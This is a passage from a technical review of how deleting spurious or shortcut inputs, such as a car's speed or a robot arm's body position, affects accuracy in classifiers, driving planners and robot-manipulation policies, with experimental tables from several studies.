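Khani and Liang used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to test the effect outside linear regression. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was a separate input indicating whether the person was wearing earrings. They used 1,000 labelled photographs for training, 50,000 unlabelled ones for self-training, and 10,000 for testing, and averaged the accuracies over 50 runs.

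| Group | Share of photographs | Full model | Core model | Core model with self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |

Deleting the earrings input lowered overall accuracy by one percentage point, but the change for individual groups ranged from a loss of 10.9 points to a gain of 25.8. Self-training recovered most of the overall loss. It also kept most of the gains for people with only lipstick or only earrings, although the linear theory predicts that it would reproduce the full model's errors.

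The second test used Wikipedia comments that people had rated as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious features were 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", all replaced by the same neutral token in the core model's input. Accuracy was 90.1% for the full model, 89.0% for the core model and 89.6% with self-training. Among comments containing "gay", deleting the terms raised accuracy by 19 points on non-toxic comments but lowered it by 40 points on toxic ones. A moderator would therefore get fewer false alarms but miss many more insults, a change that can't be seen in the 1.1-point fall in overall accuracy.

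These experiments do not show that smallest-norm training caused the losses. In CelebA, earrings and lipstick were correlated in the test photographs as well as in training, and that correlation alone would make the earrings input useful to a network that could not detect lipstick clearly. Better evidence comes from a third test, on pairs of handwritten digits, where the network identified the left digit and also received the label of the right one. Deleting that label lowered accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%, and the gap between the models shrank as training examples were added. The theory predicts this, because more examples leave fewer directions unseen.

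### Greater reliance on other spurious features

Deleting one spurious feature can increase a model's reliance on another. Suppose y = 2a + 2b + 2c, and a minimum-norm linear model receives a, b, c and two spurious features, s₁ = a − 3b and s₂ = a − 3c. With one training point at (a, b, c) = (1, 0, 0), s₁ and s₂ each get a weight of 2/3. Deleting s₂ raises the weight of s₁ to 1. The absolute error at (0, 1, 0) then rises from 4 to 5, while the error at (0, 0, 1) falls from 4 to 2.

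Khani and Liang found a small effect of this kind in CelebA. When they removed hair colour from a model that also used earrings, accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. When the earrings input took its most misleading value, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points before the removal and by 16.8 points after it.

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) analyzes a simplified classifier in which each feature adds a fixed amount of support for or against the right answer, and derives the exact condition under which removing a shortcut harms a group. The harm occurs when the core feature needed that shortcut's support to outweigh another, misleading shortcut. Suppose the core feature contributes 3, the background 2 and a watermark 4. If only the watermark is misleading, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 and the answer is right. Without the background, the total is 3 − 4 = −1 and the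 answer is wrong.

Removing the background still improves the worst case, where both shortcuts mislead, by raising the total from −3 to −1. In this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, and removal can stop once the core feature outweighs all the shortcuts that remain.

Alavi tested the prediction on photographs of land and water birds that contained two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Alavi removed a shortcut by varying it at random across the images during training.

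| Shortcuts removed | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

A driving policy's inputs can include several shortcut cues, such as speed, heading and the posted limit. The *PlanT 2.0* planner, which receives no speed input, appeared to use the speed limit instead. Researchers who delete one cue therefore need to retest the others.

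### Three costs of deletion

Deleting a feature can lower accuracy in three ways, which have different remedies. It can remove a correlation that still holds in familiar conditions, remove a real cause of the right action, or lead training to select a different model among those that fit the data.

Khani and Liang's theorem concerns the choice among models that fit the training data. More data removes the loss of accuracy if the new examples cover the unseen directions. In the first example, a second training point at (0, 1) would make both models exact, but one at (2, 0) would change nothing. An extra sensor does not reliably help, because its reading is another feature that, like s, can shift the choice for better or worse. Variety in the data also matters for telling core features from spurious ones. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*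 that even unlimited data may not identify the stable features if the spurious relationship is the same in every setting where the data were collected.

A correlation that still holds is useful when the core features are noisy or hard to learn. *Peel, Don't Whack* gives an extreme case. A network had to distinguish cats from dogs in images with four artificial marks, each matching the label 95% of the time. Ordinary training reached 99.2% accuracy on similar images but 0% on the worst group. With all four marks removed as cues, worst-group accuracy was 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone. The network had only 4,000 training images of each animal, and more might have raised the 73% figure.

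Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, find a similar trade-off in noisy linear regression. With a moderately large dataset, the penalty on large weights that minimizes error on familiar data also leaves the model relying on the spurious feature.

More data cannot correct a sensor that measures a causal feature badly. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) shows that measurement noise on causal features leads a linear model to put weight on non-causal ones, so a more precise sensor can reduce the need for them. Another option is to keep a non-causal feature that is stable. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026), Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues give the example of predicting skin cancer, where a model restricted to the causes of the disease ignores its symptoms,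 including any that look the same in both patient populations.

Such correlations often hold in new settings. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* compared models on 16 prediction tasks using health, employment and other tabular data. Models using all features were more accurate than models using only causal ones, in both familiar and new domains. This is a strong argument against deleting every non-causal input by default. The argument is weaker for cues that a policy's own actions produce, such as the brake light, because those correlations disappear once the policy controls the car.

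Deleting a feature can also lower accuracy because the feature is a real cause of the correct output. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He distinguish features that are irrelevant to a label, such as punctuation in a review, from features whose effect depends on context, such as the word "not". Even an ideal model has to use "not", and a braking policy likewise has to use speed. In the earlier example of a lorry 25 metres ahead, a car at 10 metres per second needs to brake at 2 m/s² and a car at 20 metres per second at 8 m/s². If speed is deleted, both speeds are equally common and no other input reveals the speed, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 5 m/s² for both cars. The slower car then stops 15 metres short of the lorry, and the faster one hits it at about 12 metres per second.

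No number of similar recordings would change that answer. A speed sensor would, and so would a series of camera images if the network can estimate speed from them, but either one also makes the shortcut available again.

| Cost of deletion | Can more data recover it? | Can another sensor recover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed choice among models that fit | Yes, if the data cover unseen directions | Not reliably |
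| Loss of a correlation that still holds | Only the part due to limited training | Yes, if it measures the core feature better |
| Loss of a real cause | Only if the remaining inputs reveal the cause | Yes, if it measures the cause |

Imperfect removal can lower accuracy further by damaging the core features. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on Khani and Liang's work shows a photograph of a weightlifter in which removing information about gender also obscured the weights and the bar. A more precise removal method would address this problem. Training on deliberately perturbed images can also lower accuracy, a trade-off discussed in a later section.

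### What the theorem leaves out for control

Khani and Liang compare both models on the same test inputs, and a prediction does not affect the next input. In closed loop, policies with and without a speed input will encounter different situations, so the averages E[tr] and E[r²] depend on which policy is driving.

The theorem also assumes that s remains the same function of the core features. In the first example, the full model's prediction, a + s, is correct only while s = a + 2b. If s were instead the policy's previous output, and that output were 0, the full model would predict 1 at its training point. The true value there is 2, which the core model predicts exactly.

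Khani and Liang also consider misleading values of s. They define a robust error, which uses the most damaging value of s for each input, and prove that the core model's robust error is never higher than the full model's. In CelebA, the full model's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 66.7% under these worst-case values, while the core model's stayed at 82.5%. This worst case is closer to what can happen when a policy receives its own past actions, but robust error still measures each prediction separately.

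A small difference in prediction error may also be a poor guide to control because errors can grow exponentially, as described earlier. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a smooth, deterministic policy trained only on expert data can suffer such growth even in systems where the effects of a disturbance die out on their own. Their proof resembles the regression example in that the expert's recordings fit two different systems, and a policy that imitates the expert well must destabilise one of them. Sufficiently varied expert data avoid the problem.

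Finally, squared error gives equal weight to mistakes of equal size. In the braking example, braking at 5 m/s² is off by 3 m/s² for both cars, so the needless hard stop and the collision count the same. Deleting a feature could therefore increase the mean squared error while preventing collisions, or reduce the error while causing more of them.

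## Removing speed and motion history from driving policies

Under Khani and Liang's condition, training data alone may not reveal whether deleting a feature will help. Researchers have tested removing a car's own motion from the inputs of driving policies, with conflicting results. Removing past motion raised one planner's closed-loop score by about 25 points out of 100, while removing ego state lowered another's NAVSIM score by 0.6 points. The question still matters for current models such as Alpamayo-1.5, in which motion history outweighed camera input about tenfold.

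### ChauffeurNet's history dropout

An early remedy withheld the car's motion history only some of the time. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) trained a network at Waymo on about 60 days of expert driving. The network plans the next two seconds of driving from top-down drawings of the road, traffic lights, route and surrounding vehicles. Another drawing shows the car's own positions over the past eight seconds as a trail of dots. A network could learn to stop at a stop sign only if this trail shows the car already slowing down, and such a network would never begin to slow down, and so never stop, when driving the car itself.

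To prevent this, the researchers erased the trail in a random half of the training examples, leaving only the dot for the current position. The drawings are always centred on the car, so the dot is always in the same place and gives no information about motion. In those examples, the network has to predict the expert's next move from the road and the traffic. When it drives, it receives the full trail.

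Erasing the trail also removes useful information about the car's speed, which the network does not receive as a separate input. In an example without a trail, its prediction for the car's next position was therefore spread out along the road. A car that has stood still for eight seconds should also appear as a single dot, so the network may confuse a long stop with a missing history. The researchers had removed long stationary periods from the training data, which would make that confusion rarer in training.

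Every version that Bansal and colleagues tested used dropout, so their results don't show how much it contributed. The simplest version, plain cloning with dropout, hit a parked car in about half of 20 simulated scenarios. It also did not recover in any of the 20 scenarios that started away from the lane centre. The full version was also trained on artificially disturbed paths, with penalties for collisions and leaving the road, and it hit the parked car in 10% of scenarios. It responded correctly in 20 scenarios with and without stop signs, and in 20 with and without other vehicles. The full version therefore used the right cues in these tests, but dropout may have contributed little to that result.

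### PlanTF and the current state

*Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares different inputs describing the car's own state on nuPlan, a benchmark that starts from real recordings and lets the planner drive for 15 seconds in simulation. Other road users either replay their recorded movements (the non-reactive test) or respond to the car using a simple rule-based model (the reactive test). The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, progress, comfort and other terms.

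The researchers trained versions of one planner that differed in what information they received about the car. The first received the car's past motion. The others received only its current state, starting with position and heading and adding speed, acceleration and steering angle one at a time. The final version, called PlanTF, received the full current state, with random dropout during training. The researchers tested the versions on 280 ordinary scenarios and 280 hard ones, chosen because a strong rule-based planner had done badly on them.

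| Information about the car | Open-loop score | Non-reactive | Reactive | Non-reactive, hard | Reactive, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.3 | 61.0 | 59.9 | 52.0 | 49.3 |
| Position and heading | 81.1 | 86.0 | 79.4 | 68.4 | 63.1 |
| + speed | 86.4 | 81.3 | 75.8 | 68.2 | 62.5 |
| + acceleration | 87.7 | 81.8 | 74.5 | 68.7 | 54.9 |
| + steering angle | 88.5 | 83.3 | 77.5 | 65.2 | 56.0 |
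| All of the current state, with dropout | 87.1 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 72.7 | 61.7 |

In the ordinary scenarios, shown in the first three score columns, the planner with past motion had the highest open-loop score and by far the lowest closed-loop scores. Variation between training runs can't explain so large a gap, since none of the paper's versions with past motion scored above 65.8 in the non-reactive test.

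The benefit of the current state is less clear. All coordinates are relative to the car, so the version given only position and heading effectively had no information about its own motion. It still beat every version that added speed, acceleration or steering without dropout, except for a 0.2-point deficit in one hard test. The current state is a much better input than past motion, but adding it improved closed-loop driving only when the planner was trained with dropout, and even then not in every test.

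The steering angle is one example of the harm. In one left turn, Cheng and colleagues changed the steering input from 0.15 to 0.5 radians but kept the scene the same. The planner without dropout then chose a path off the road.

The benefit of removing past motion also depended on the rest of the training. Cheng and colleagues randomly shifted the car's starting state during training so that the planner would learn to recover from drift, then recentred the scene on the shifted car. This raised the position-and-heading planner's non-reactive score from 71.9 to 86.0. A similar treatment, which also adjusted the target path, left the history planner at about 65. Without shifts, removing the history raised the score by only 6 points. A planner that extrapolates its own motion apparently gains little from training on recoveries.

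None of these scores separates collisions from slow progress or discomfort, so the experiments show that past motion made closed-loop driving worse overall, but not how it affected the collision rate.

### How dropout differs from deletion

PlanTF's dropout works on the individual measurements. The network converts each one into a list of numbers, called a token, and combines the tokens by attention, which is a weighted average with learned weights:

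z = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the content of token i, kᵢ is a key computed from that token, and q is a learned query that determines which tokens count most. During training, the planner drops each of the speed, acceleration and steering tokens with probability 0.75, and both sums run only over the tokens that remain. Dropping the speed is therefore different from setting it to zero, which made VAD plan to stay almost still.

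If the three measurements are dropped independently, 42% of training examples contain none of them and only 1.6% contain all three. In use, the planner always receives all three.

Deletion and dropout minimise different losses. If o is the scene, s is the ego state, a is the expert's action and p is the probability of dropping s, training with dropout minimises

p · E[ℓ(π(o, missing), a)] + (1 − p) · E[ℓ(π(o, s), a)]

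Setting p to 1 gives deletion, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary cloning. For any value in between, the second term still rewards the policy for using the shortcut whenever s is present.

Dropout, which hides the previous action in some training frames, does not guarantee that a network will stop copying it. In the example of the 100-frame stop, suppose the network receives its previous action in a random half of the frames. It could copy that action when it is available, with an error of about 1%, and use the image otherwise, with an error of 5%. Its training error would be about 3%, lower than the 5% it would get by always using the image. But the previous action is always available during driving, so the network would copy it every time and never brake for the pedestrian. Dropout works only if a network that has learned to drive without the previous action keeps using what it learned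 when that action is available.

This seems to have happened in PlanTF. With dropout, the end of the planned path was less sensitive to the car's speed, acceleration and steering angle. Non-reactive scores rose with the dropout rate, from 77.3 without dropout to 81.7, 83.7 and 86.5 at rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. However, the paper elsewhere gives the planner without dropout a score of about 83, so the gain could be anywhere between 3 and 9 points.

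Dropout beat deletion most clearly in open loop, where PlanTF scored 87.1 and the position-and-heading planner 81.1. In closed loop, its advantage was about one point or less in ordinary scenarios. In hard scenarios, PlanTF scored 4.2 points higher with non-reactive traffic and 1.4 points lower with reactive traffic. Most of the closed-loop benefit therefore came from training the planner to manage without the cue, and giving the cue back added little on average.

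### What PlanT 2.0 lost with its speed input

Gerstenecker and colleagues left the car's speed out of the inputs to their planner, PlanT 2.0, because of causal confusion. They give no figures for this confusion, but the planner still drove very well without this input, with a driving score of 92.4 on Bench2Drive.

The policy's weakness was that it appeared to infer the car's speed from the speed limit, so in tests with limits of 50, 100 and 120 km/h, it planned to stop closer to a crossing pedestrian as the limit rose. Braking at a constant 6 m/s², a car stops in 16 metres from 50 km/h, 64 metres from 100 km/h and 93 metres from 120 km/h. A real car could be travelling at any speed below the limit, so the assumed stopping distance could be badly wrong.

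The error can affect the throttle and brakes even though the controller that operates them receives the car's speed. PlanT 2.0 outputs positions a quarter of a second apart, and the controller calculates a target speed from the distance between the third and fourth. Suppose the car has already slowed to 2 metres per second, but the planner predicts a higher speed at that point and places those two positions one metre apart. The controller then sets a target of 4 metres per second and accelerates towards the pedestrian. Gerstenecker and colleagues warn of this failure but did not test it in closed loop.

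The planner's input also does not indicate whether the car has already stopped. In the earlier test with a parked vehicle about to pull out, the planner selected 36 km/h at close range. A car that had braked early might be standing still at that point, waiting for the other vehicle, but the planner would receive the same input as if the car were moving. A driver who knew the car had stopped would have a reason to keep waiting.

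The researchers suggest carefully adding the current speed as an input or training a separate classifier to detect when the car must brake for a hazard. The classifier could determine when to brake, but the planner would still need the speed to estimate the stopping distance.

### EponaX on the road

A planner that receives video may be able to estimate its speed without a speed input. The Horizon Robotics World Model Team (2026) tested this in *EponaX* with a model trained on about 35,000 hours of driving. The model receives route guidance and images from six cameras, with four successive frames on NAVSIM and three on the vehicle. The team compared versions with and without the current ego action, which describes what the car is doing at that moment.

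| | With current action | Without current action |
|---|---|---|
| PDMS on NAVSIM version 1 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| EPDMS on navhard | 39.1 | 40.8 |
| Successful starts on the road | 13.3% | 91.5% |
| Successful braking and avoidance on the road | 3.4% | 48.0% |
| Driver interventions in one lap | 63 | 8 |

EponaX's 1.7-point gain on navhard is small enough that it could easily be due to the choice of scenes. Navhard is the harder split of NAVSIM's second version. It uses the two-stage test described earlier and has only 225 groups of scenes. For a different pair of planners, *GWMDriveVLA* found a 1.79-point difference on navhard with a 95% interval from −1.52 to 5.55.

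On the road, the driver had to intervene about every 310 metres when the policy received the current action as input, and about every 2.4 kilometres when it did not. The team reports that the version with this input tended to continue its current action even when the traffic changed. That would explain both kinds of failure, since a stopped car would stay stopped and a moving one would keep going.

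Each version drove only one lap of a route in Shanghai about 20 km long. If interventions were independent and equally likely with both versions, a split as uneven as 63 to 8 would occur by chance less than once in a billion comparisons. But traffic varied between laps, and any difference between the laps, such as in congestion or the driver's caution, would affect the whole count. One long traffic jam could produce dozens of failed starts. Traffic alone seems unlikely to explain an eightfold difference, but one lap per version is too few to estimate the size of the difference reliably.

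The safety driver also judged whether each start or braking response was prompt and appropriate, and the paper does not report that the driver was unaware of which version was running. It gives percentages without the number of starts or braking events. In another comparison on the same route, a version with nearly the same benchmark scores and nine interventions succeeded in 76.3% of braking and avoidance events, 28 percentage points above the version without the current action. The braking measure may therefore vary a lot between laps or with other design details.

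An intervention also doesn't always mean a near miss. In the finished model's 240 km of road tests, the Horizon Robotics team attributed only 12 of 64 interventions to wide turns and other safety-related causes. Most of the rest concerned traffic lights or navigation. The paper gives no such breakdown for the one-lap comparison. Its closest measure to an unsafe-event rate is the braking result, and even the better version failed in more than half of those events.

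### GWMDriveVLA and the blurred camera

*GWMDriveVLA* reports a better-controlled experiment with the opposite conclusion. Its planner uses a vision-language model and receives the ego state, a navigation command and one front-camera image. The researchers trained it by imitation with three random seeds, then trained three more copies without ego state. Removing ego state lowered the average PDMS by 0.629 points, from 86.827 to 86.198. Removing the navigation command lowered it by only 0.204 points, which was not statistically significant.

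The researchers also tested the planners on blurred images. Blur lowered the scores of both versions, but it lowered the score of the version without ego state by 0.609 points more. On blurred images, that version scored about 1.2 points lower than the version with ego state. Both differences were significant when the researchers resampled the 136 recorded drives, although that method does not account for all the variation between training runs.

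The paper treats the larger drop under blur as a loss of robustness. For a car with a dirty camera it would be, because blur does not affect a speed reading and the planner could still use it. But removing ego state could also cause a larger drop by making the planner depend more on its camera, which is the purpose of removing a shortcut. The paper itself points out that a planner can show a small drop because it ignores the camera, and elsewhere it measures reliance on vision by replacing every image with plain grey. Comparing the planners with and without ego state in that way would help show which explanation is right.

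### When the training method reverses the effect

Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *DriveMLP* that the same input can harm a planner trained by imitation and help one trained by reinforcement learning. They gave some small networks the car's speed, acceleration, steering angle and rate of turn, withheld all four from others, and tested the networks in closed loop on nuPlan with non-reactive traffic.

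| Network and training | Without ego state | With ego state |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, behaviour cloning | 54.9 | 53.6 |
| Transformer, behaviour cloning | 61.3 | 54.8 |
| Simple network, reinforcement learning | 78.8 | 90.4 |

The reinforcement-learning version drove in simulation during training, so its speed resulted from its own earlier actions. It received more reward the closer it stayed to the expert's position and speed. If it copied an earlier mistake, it moved further from the expert and lost reward, which discouraged copying. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that this training teaches a network how its motion and decisions are related, while cloning can pick up a false correlation.

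Reinforcement learning may instead have made speed more necessary, since the reward depended partly on matching the expert's speed. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations. The cloned networks were also poor drivers, and the 1.3-point difference for the simple one could be noise, as the table has only one score per version. The 11.6-point loss in the last row is much harder to dismiss, and it shows that a good closed-loop planner can need its ego state.

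### Explaining the opposite results

The studies removed different signals and used different tests, as the next table shows.

| Study | Input removed | Could video reveal the car's motion? | Test | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Past motion, speed, acceleration and steering | No video | nuPlan, closed loop | +25.0 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Speed, acceleration and steering | No video | nuPlan, closed loop | +2.7 |
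| Canevaro and colleagues, cloning | Ego state | No video | nuPlan, closed loop | +1.3 and +6.5 |
| Canevaro and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Ego state | No video | nuPlan, closed loop | −11.6 |
| Horizon Robotics team | Current action | Yes, several frames | NAVSIM version 1 | −0.5 |
| Horizon Robotics team | Current action | Yes, several frames | Navhard | +1.7 |
| Horizon Robotics team | Current action | Yes, several frames | One lap on the road | 63 interventions fell to 8 |
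| *GWMDriveVLA* | Ego state | No, one frame | NAVSIM version 1 | −0.6 |

The choice of test explains much of the apparent conflict. EponaX and the *GWMDriveVLA* planner both lost about half a point on NAVSIM version 1, the only test they share. Their results seem to conflict only when EponaX's road results are compared with the other planner's NAVSIM result. In NAVSIM version 1, a planner makes one plan from a state that a human driver reached, so a habit of continuing the current motion can do little harm. The TransFuser copy trained without speed and acceleration also lost 1.5 to 2.6 points on this test. For planners trained by imitation, every closed-loop comparison in the table favours removal.

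Video input could also affect how much a planner loses when ego state is removed. EponaX can estimate its speed from successive frames, but the *GWMDriveVLA* planner sees a single image, which contains almost no information about speed, so it should lose more. Its NAVSIM score fell only slightly more than EponaX's, however, and neither study varied the number of frames with and without the ego input. That experiment would also need a closed-loop test, because a network that can estimate its past motion from video can also copy that motion.

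The signals differ too. The current action is close to the planner's required output, which may make it easier to copy than a broader set of measurements. Neither study tested both signals in one planner. The studies also differ in model size, training data and number of cameras, any of which could affect how much a planner relies on its own motion.

The training method probably does not explain this conflict, because both planners learned mainly from recorded driving. However, a finding that ego state harms planners trained by behaviour cloning may not apply to planners trained in closed loop.

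### AdaptiveAD and limited ego influence

Another approach keeps the ego state but restricts where it enters the network. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* that planners such as VAD add it too early, when they combine the camera images into a top-down map of features. The planning stage can then rely on speed and make little use of the scene.

The AdaptiveAD planner has two branches. The first builds its map without ego state and proposes a path based on the scene. The second uses ego state and proposes a path based largely on the car's motion. A final module combines the proposals using attention, with weights that depend on the scene. Because the first branch cannot correct its map for the car's movement, the map blurs moving objects. The researchers therefore train this branch to produce a map closer to the sharper one from the second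 branch.

They tested reliance on ego state by giving both planners a false speed.

| Speed given to the planner | NAVSIM score, VAD | NAVSIM score, AdaptiveAD | Bench2Drive driving score, VAD | Bench2Drive driving score, AdaptiveAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 81.2 | 86.4 | 44.4 | 49.5 |
| Half the true speed | 78.5 | 84.6 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 67.9 | 76.6 | 22.8 | 29.9 |
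| Zero | 51.5 | 61.4 | 14.6 | 19.9 |

AdaptiveAD scored higher than VAD in every row, which Tang and colleagues present as evidence of reduced reliance on speed. But it also scored higher before the speed input was changed. On Bench2Drive, the closed-loop test, setting the speed to zero lowered VAD's score by 29.7 points and AdaptiveAD's by 29.6. On nuScenes, the same change multiplied VAD's displacement error by 9.1 and AdaptiveAD's by 8.7. The benefit was somewhat clearer on NAVSIM, where VAD lost 29.7 points and AdaptiveAD lost 25.0. These results suggest that AdaptiveAD is a better planner but depends on its speed reading almost as much as VAD does. Some dependence is appropriate, because speed is a mixed cue.

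The separate effect of the two branches appears only in open-loop results on nuScenes. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes these scores as dominated by ego status. Adding the second branch and the fusion module raised the average displacement error from 0.57 to 0.62 metres and lowered the collision rate from 0.22% to 0.15%, a difference of roughly four collisions in about 6,000 test samples. Sharpening the first branch's map lowered the collision rate to 0.08%, but two later additions that improved displacement error raised it to 0.12%.

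Tang and colleagues object that dropout can make a network harder to train when the network must also detect objects and map the road. They did not test this in their ablations, which include neither a version with dropout nor one without any ego state.

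## Removing body-position and camera inputs from robot-arm policies

A robot arm's proprioceptive state is the equivalent of a car's ego state. The results of removing this input differ even more between studies than they do for driving. On the same simulated benchmark, one policy scored slightly higher without it, while another's success rate fell from 94.5% to 24.5%.

### How an arm repeats memorised movements

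When every demonstration takes place at the same table, the arm passes through nearly the same positions each time, so a policy can predict the next movement from the arm's position. Suppose the table is 80 cm high and the demonstrator always closes the gripper around a pen at a height of 82 cm. The policy can learn to lower the gripper to 82 cm and close it, whatever the cameras show. The gripper would then close 8 cm above the pen at a 72 cm table and hit the tabletop at a 90 cm table.

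Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, explain why training favours the position input. As a gripper closes, the camera image changes by only a few pixels, but the position input gives the gripper opening as a single number. Using that number lowers the training loss faster, so the visual part of the network learns less. To find out when this matters, they let a vision-only policy control a simulated arm and replaced ten steps at a time with actions from a policy that also received the position input. The replacement did little harm during steady movement but noticeable harm when the movement had to change. For example, it did harm when the arm had to locate the part it was assembling, because the arm's own position cannot show where that part is.

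### Trials at new table heights

For the pen task, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 300 demonstrations, about five hours of data, all with the table at 80 cm and the pen holder in the same place. The table below compares the result given earlier (first row) with three alternatives. Each entry is the number of successes in 30 trials.

| Position input | Wrist cameras | 72 cm | 80 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
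| Yes | One, normal | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Yes, with random height errors in training | One, normal | 24 | 30 | 11 |
| No | One, normal | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| No | Two, wide-angle | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The random errors were at most 5 cm, while the new tables were 8 cm lower and 10 cm higher than the original. Success fell as the table moved further outside the range of the errors. Demonstrations at heights from 75 to 84 cm, a range that also excluded both new heights, helped less, raising average success at those heights to only 11.7%.

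Removing the position input also helped with sideways shifts, though less completely. With the pen holder 5 or 10 cm from its usual place, success rose from zero to 58%. In a shirt-folding task with the arms shifted sideways, it rose from 18% to 83%.

Removing the inputs barely changed success rates in familiar conditions. Three pick-and-place tasks stayed at 100%, shirt folding went from 100% to 96.7%, and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator went from 90% to 93.3%. With 30 trials per task, each change amounts to one trial.

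### Relative actions and sufficient camera coverage

These gains depended on two conditions. The first is that the policy outputs the gripper's displacement. Zhao and colleagues also trained policies without position input that output absolute gripper positions, absolute joint angles or changes in joint angle. All three succeeded every time in familiar conditions and never when the table height or the holder's position changed. A policy that outputs absolute positions can still memorise a path, because it can output the memorised positions directly. Changes in joint angle fail because the same change moves the gripper differently depending on the starting angles.

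The second condition is that the cameras show everything relevant to the task. Policies without position input succeeded more often as the wrist cameras covered more of the scene, but the best result came from removing the overhead camera.

| Cameras | Success at new heights | Success with holder moved |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead only | 21.7% | 13.3% |
| Overhead and one normal wrist camera | 86.7% | 26.7% |
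| Overhead and two wide-angle wrist cameras | 98.3% | 58.3% |
| Two wide-angle wrist cameras only | 100% | 100% |

In harder tests, removing the overhead camera raised the policy's success rate from zero to 100% with a 100 cm table, and from zero to 80% when the holder was 20 cm from its usual place.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar images. A wrist camera moves with the arm, so its view of the pen stays much the same at any table height, while the overhead view changes. Alternatively, the policy may have estimated the arm's absolute position from the overhead image and so used the same shortcut. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

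Zhao and colleagues warn that a policy that relies only on images may be sensitive to the background, so moving the robot and table to another part of a room may require more fine-tuning.

### The opposite result on LIBERO

LIBERO is a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, grouped into suites that vary the layout, object, goal or task length. On four suites, Zhao and colleagues' policy averaged 93.8% with position input and 94.5% without it.

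In *Let It Be Simple*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtained a very different result when they removed a policy's inputs one at a time. The paper is mainly about generating the policy's actions in one pass through the network instead of ten.

| Input removed | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 99.6% | 96.8% | 85.2% | 94.5% |
| Proprioceptive state | 33.8% | 18.2% | 44.0% | 2.0% | 24.5% |
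| Image | 82.2% | 96.0% | 85.4% | 31.8% | 73.9% |
| Wrist camera | 92.2% | 96.4% | 88.0% | 53.2% | 82.5% |

The policy without position input failed only in closed loop. In open loop, its error in matching recorded demonstrations was 0.93 to 1.03 times the full policy's.

To locate the failure, Chen and colleagues took 18 runs in which the policy without position input had failed and saved the exact state of the simulator just before the grasp. They then restarted each run from that state twice under each policy. The full policy succeeded in 94.4% of these restarts and the policy without position input in 5.6%. When they restarted from the moment of the grasp, the rates were 91.7% and 5.6%. The arm was therefore still in a recoverable position, and the missing input caused the failures.

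The 5.6% figure partly reflects the researchers' choice of runs that this policy had already failed. When they also restarted from runs in which the full policy had succeeded, the policy without position input succeeded in 38.9% of restarts before the grasp and 50.0% at the grasp, compared with 100% for the full policy. Drift earlier in the run therefore explains only some of the failures without position input.

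Chen and colleagues point out that because LIBERO's scenes are fixed, a network can estimate the arm's position largely from images. They tentatively suggest that the position input matters because it provides this information in an easily learned form. If so, deleting the input would have one of the three drawbacks described earlier, that of changing which model is chosen among those that fit the data equally well.

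The fixed scenes also limit what either LIBERO result can show about shortcuts. The one-step policy still succeeded in 96.0% of Object tasks with the image removed, so a memorised movement is often enough to complete the task. A policy could therefore score well while relying heavily on the arm's position.

### Explaining the disagreement

The two policies differ in several ways.

| | State-free policy | One-step policy |
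|---|---|---|
| Average with and without position | 93.8% and 94.5% | 94.5% and 24.5% |
| Model | π0, built on a vision-language model of about 3 billion parameters | About 109 million active parameters |
| Actions | Gripper displacement | Seven numbers per step, not identified as relative or absolute |
| Cameras | LIBERO's own limited views | A main view and a wrist view |
| Training | Fine-tuned separately on each suite | 50,000 steps, weighted towards one-step generation |

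The type of action is probably not the main reason. In the pen task, policies without position input succeeded every time in familiar conditions with all four action types. The cameras seem to have been similar, and Chen and colleagues report that generating actions in ten passes did not restore the performance lost from missing inputs. The model's size and earlier training are therefore the most likely explanations.

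It also matters whether researchers retrain a policy after removing an input. Chen and colleagues do not say outright that they did, but the accurate open-loop predictions suggest it. *ViewPACT* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on LIBERO. In its table, ACT is a transformer that predicts short sequences of actions, and the diffusion policies generate actions by gradually removing noise.

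| Policy | With state | State blanked in testing | Retrained without state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 64.6% | 19.3% | 67.8% |
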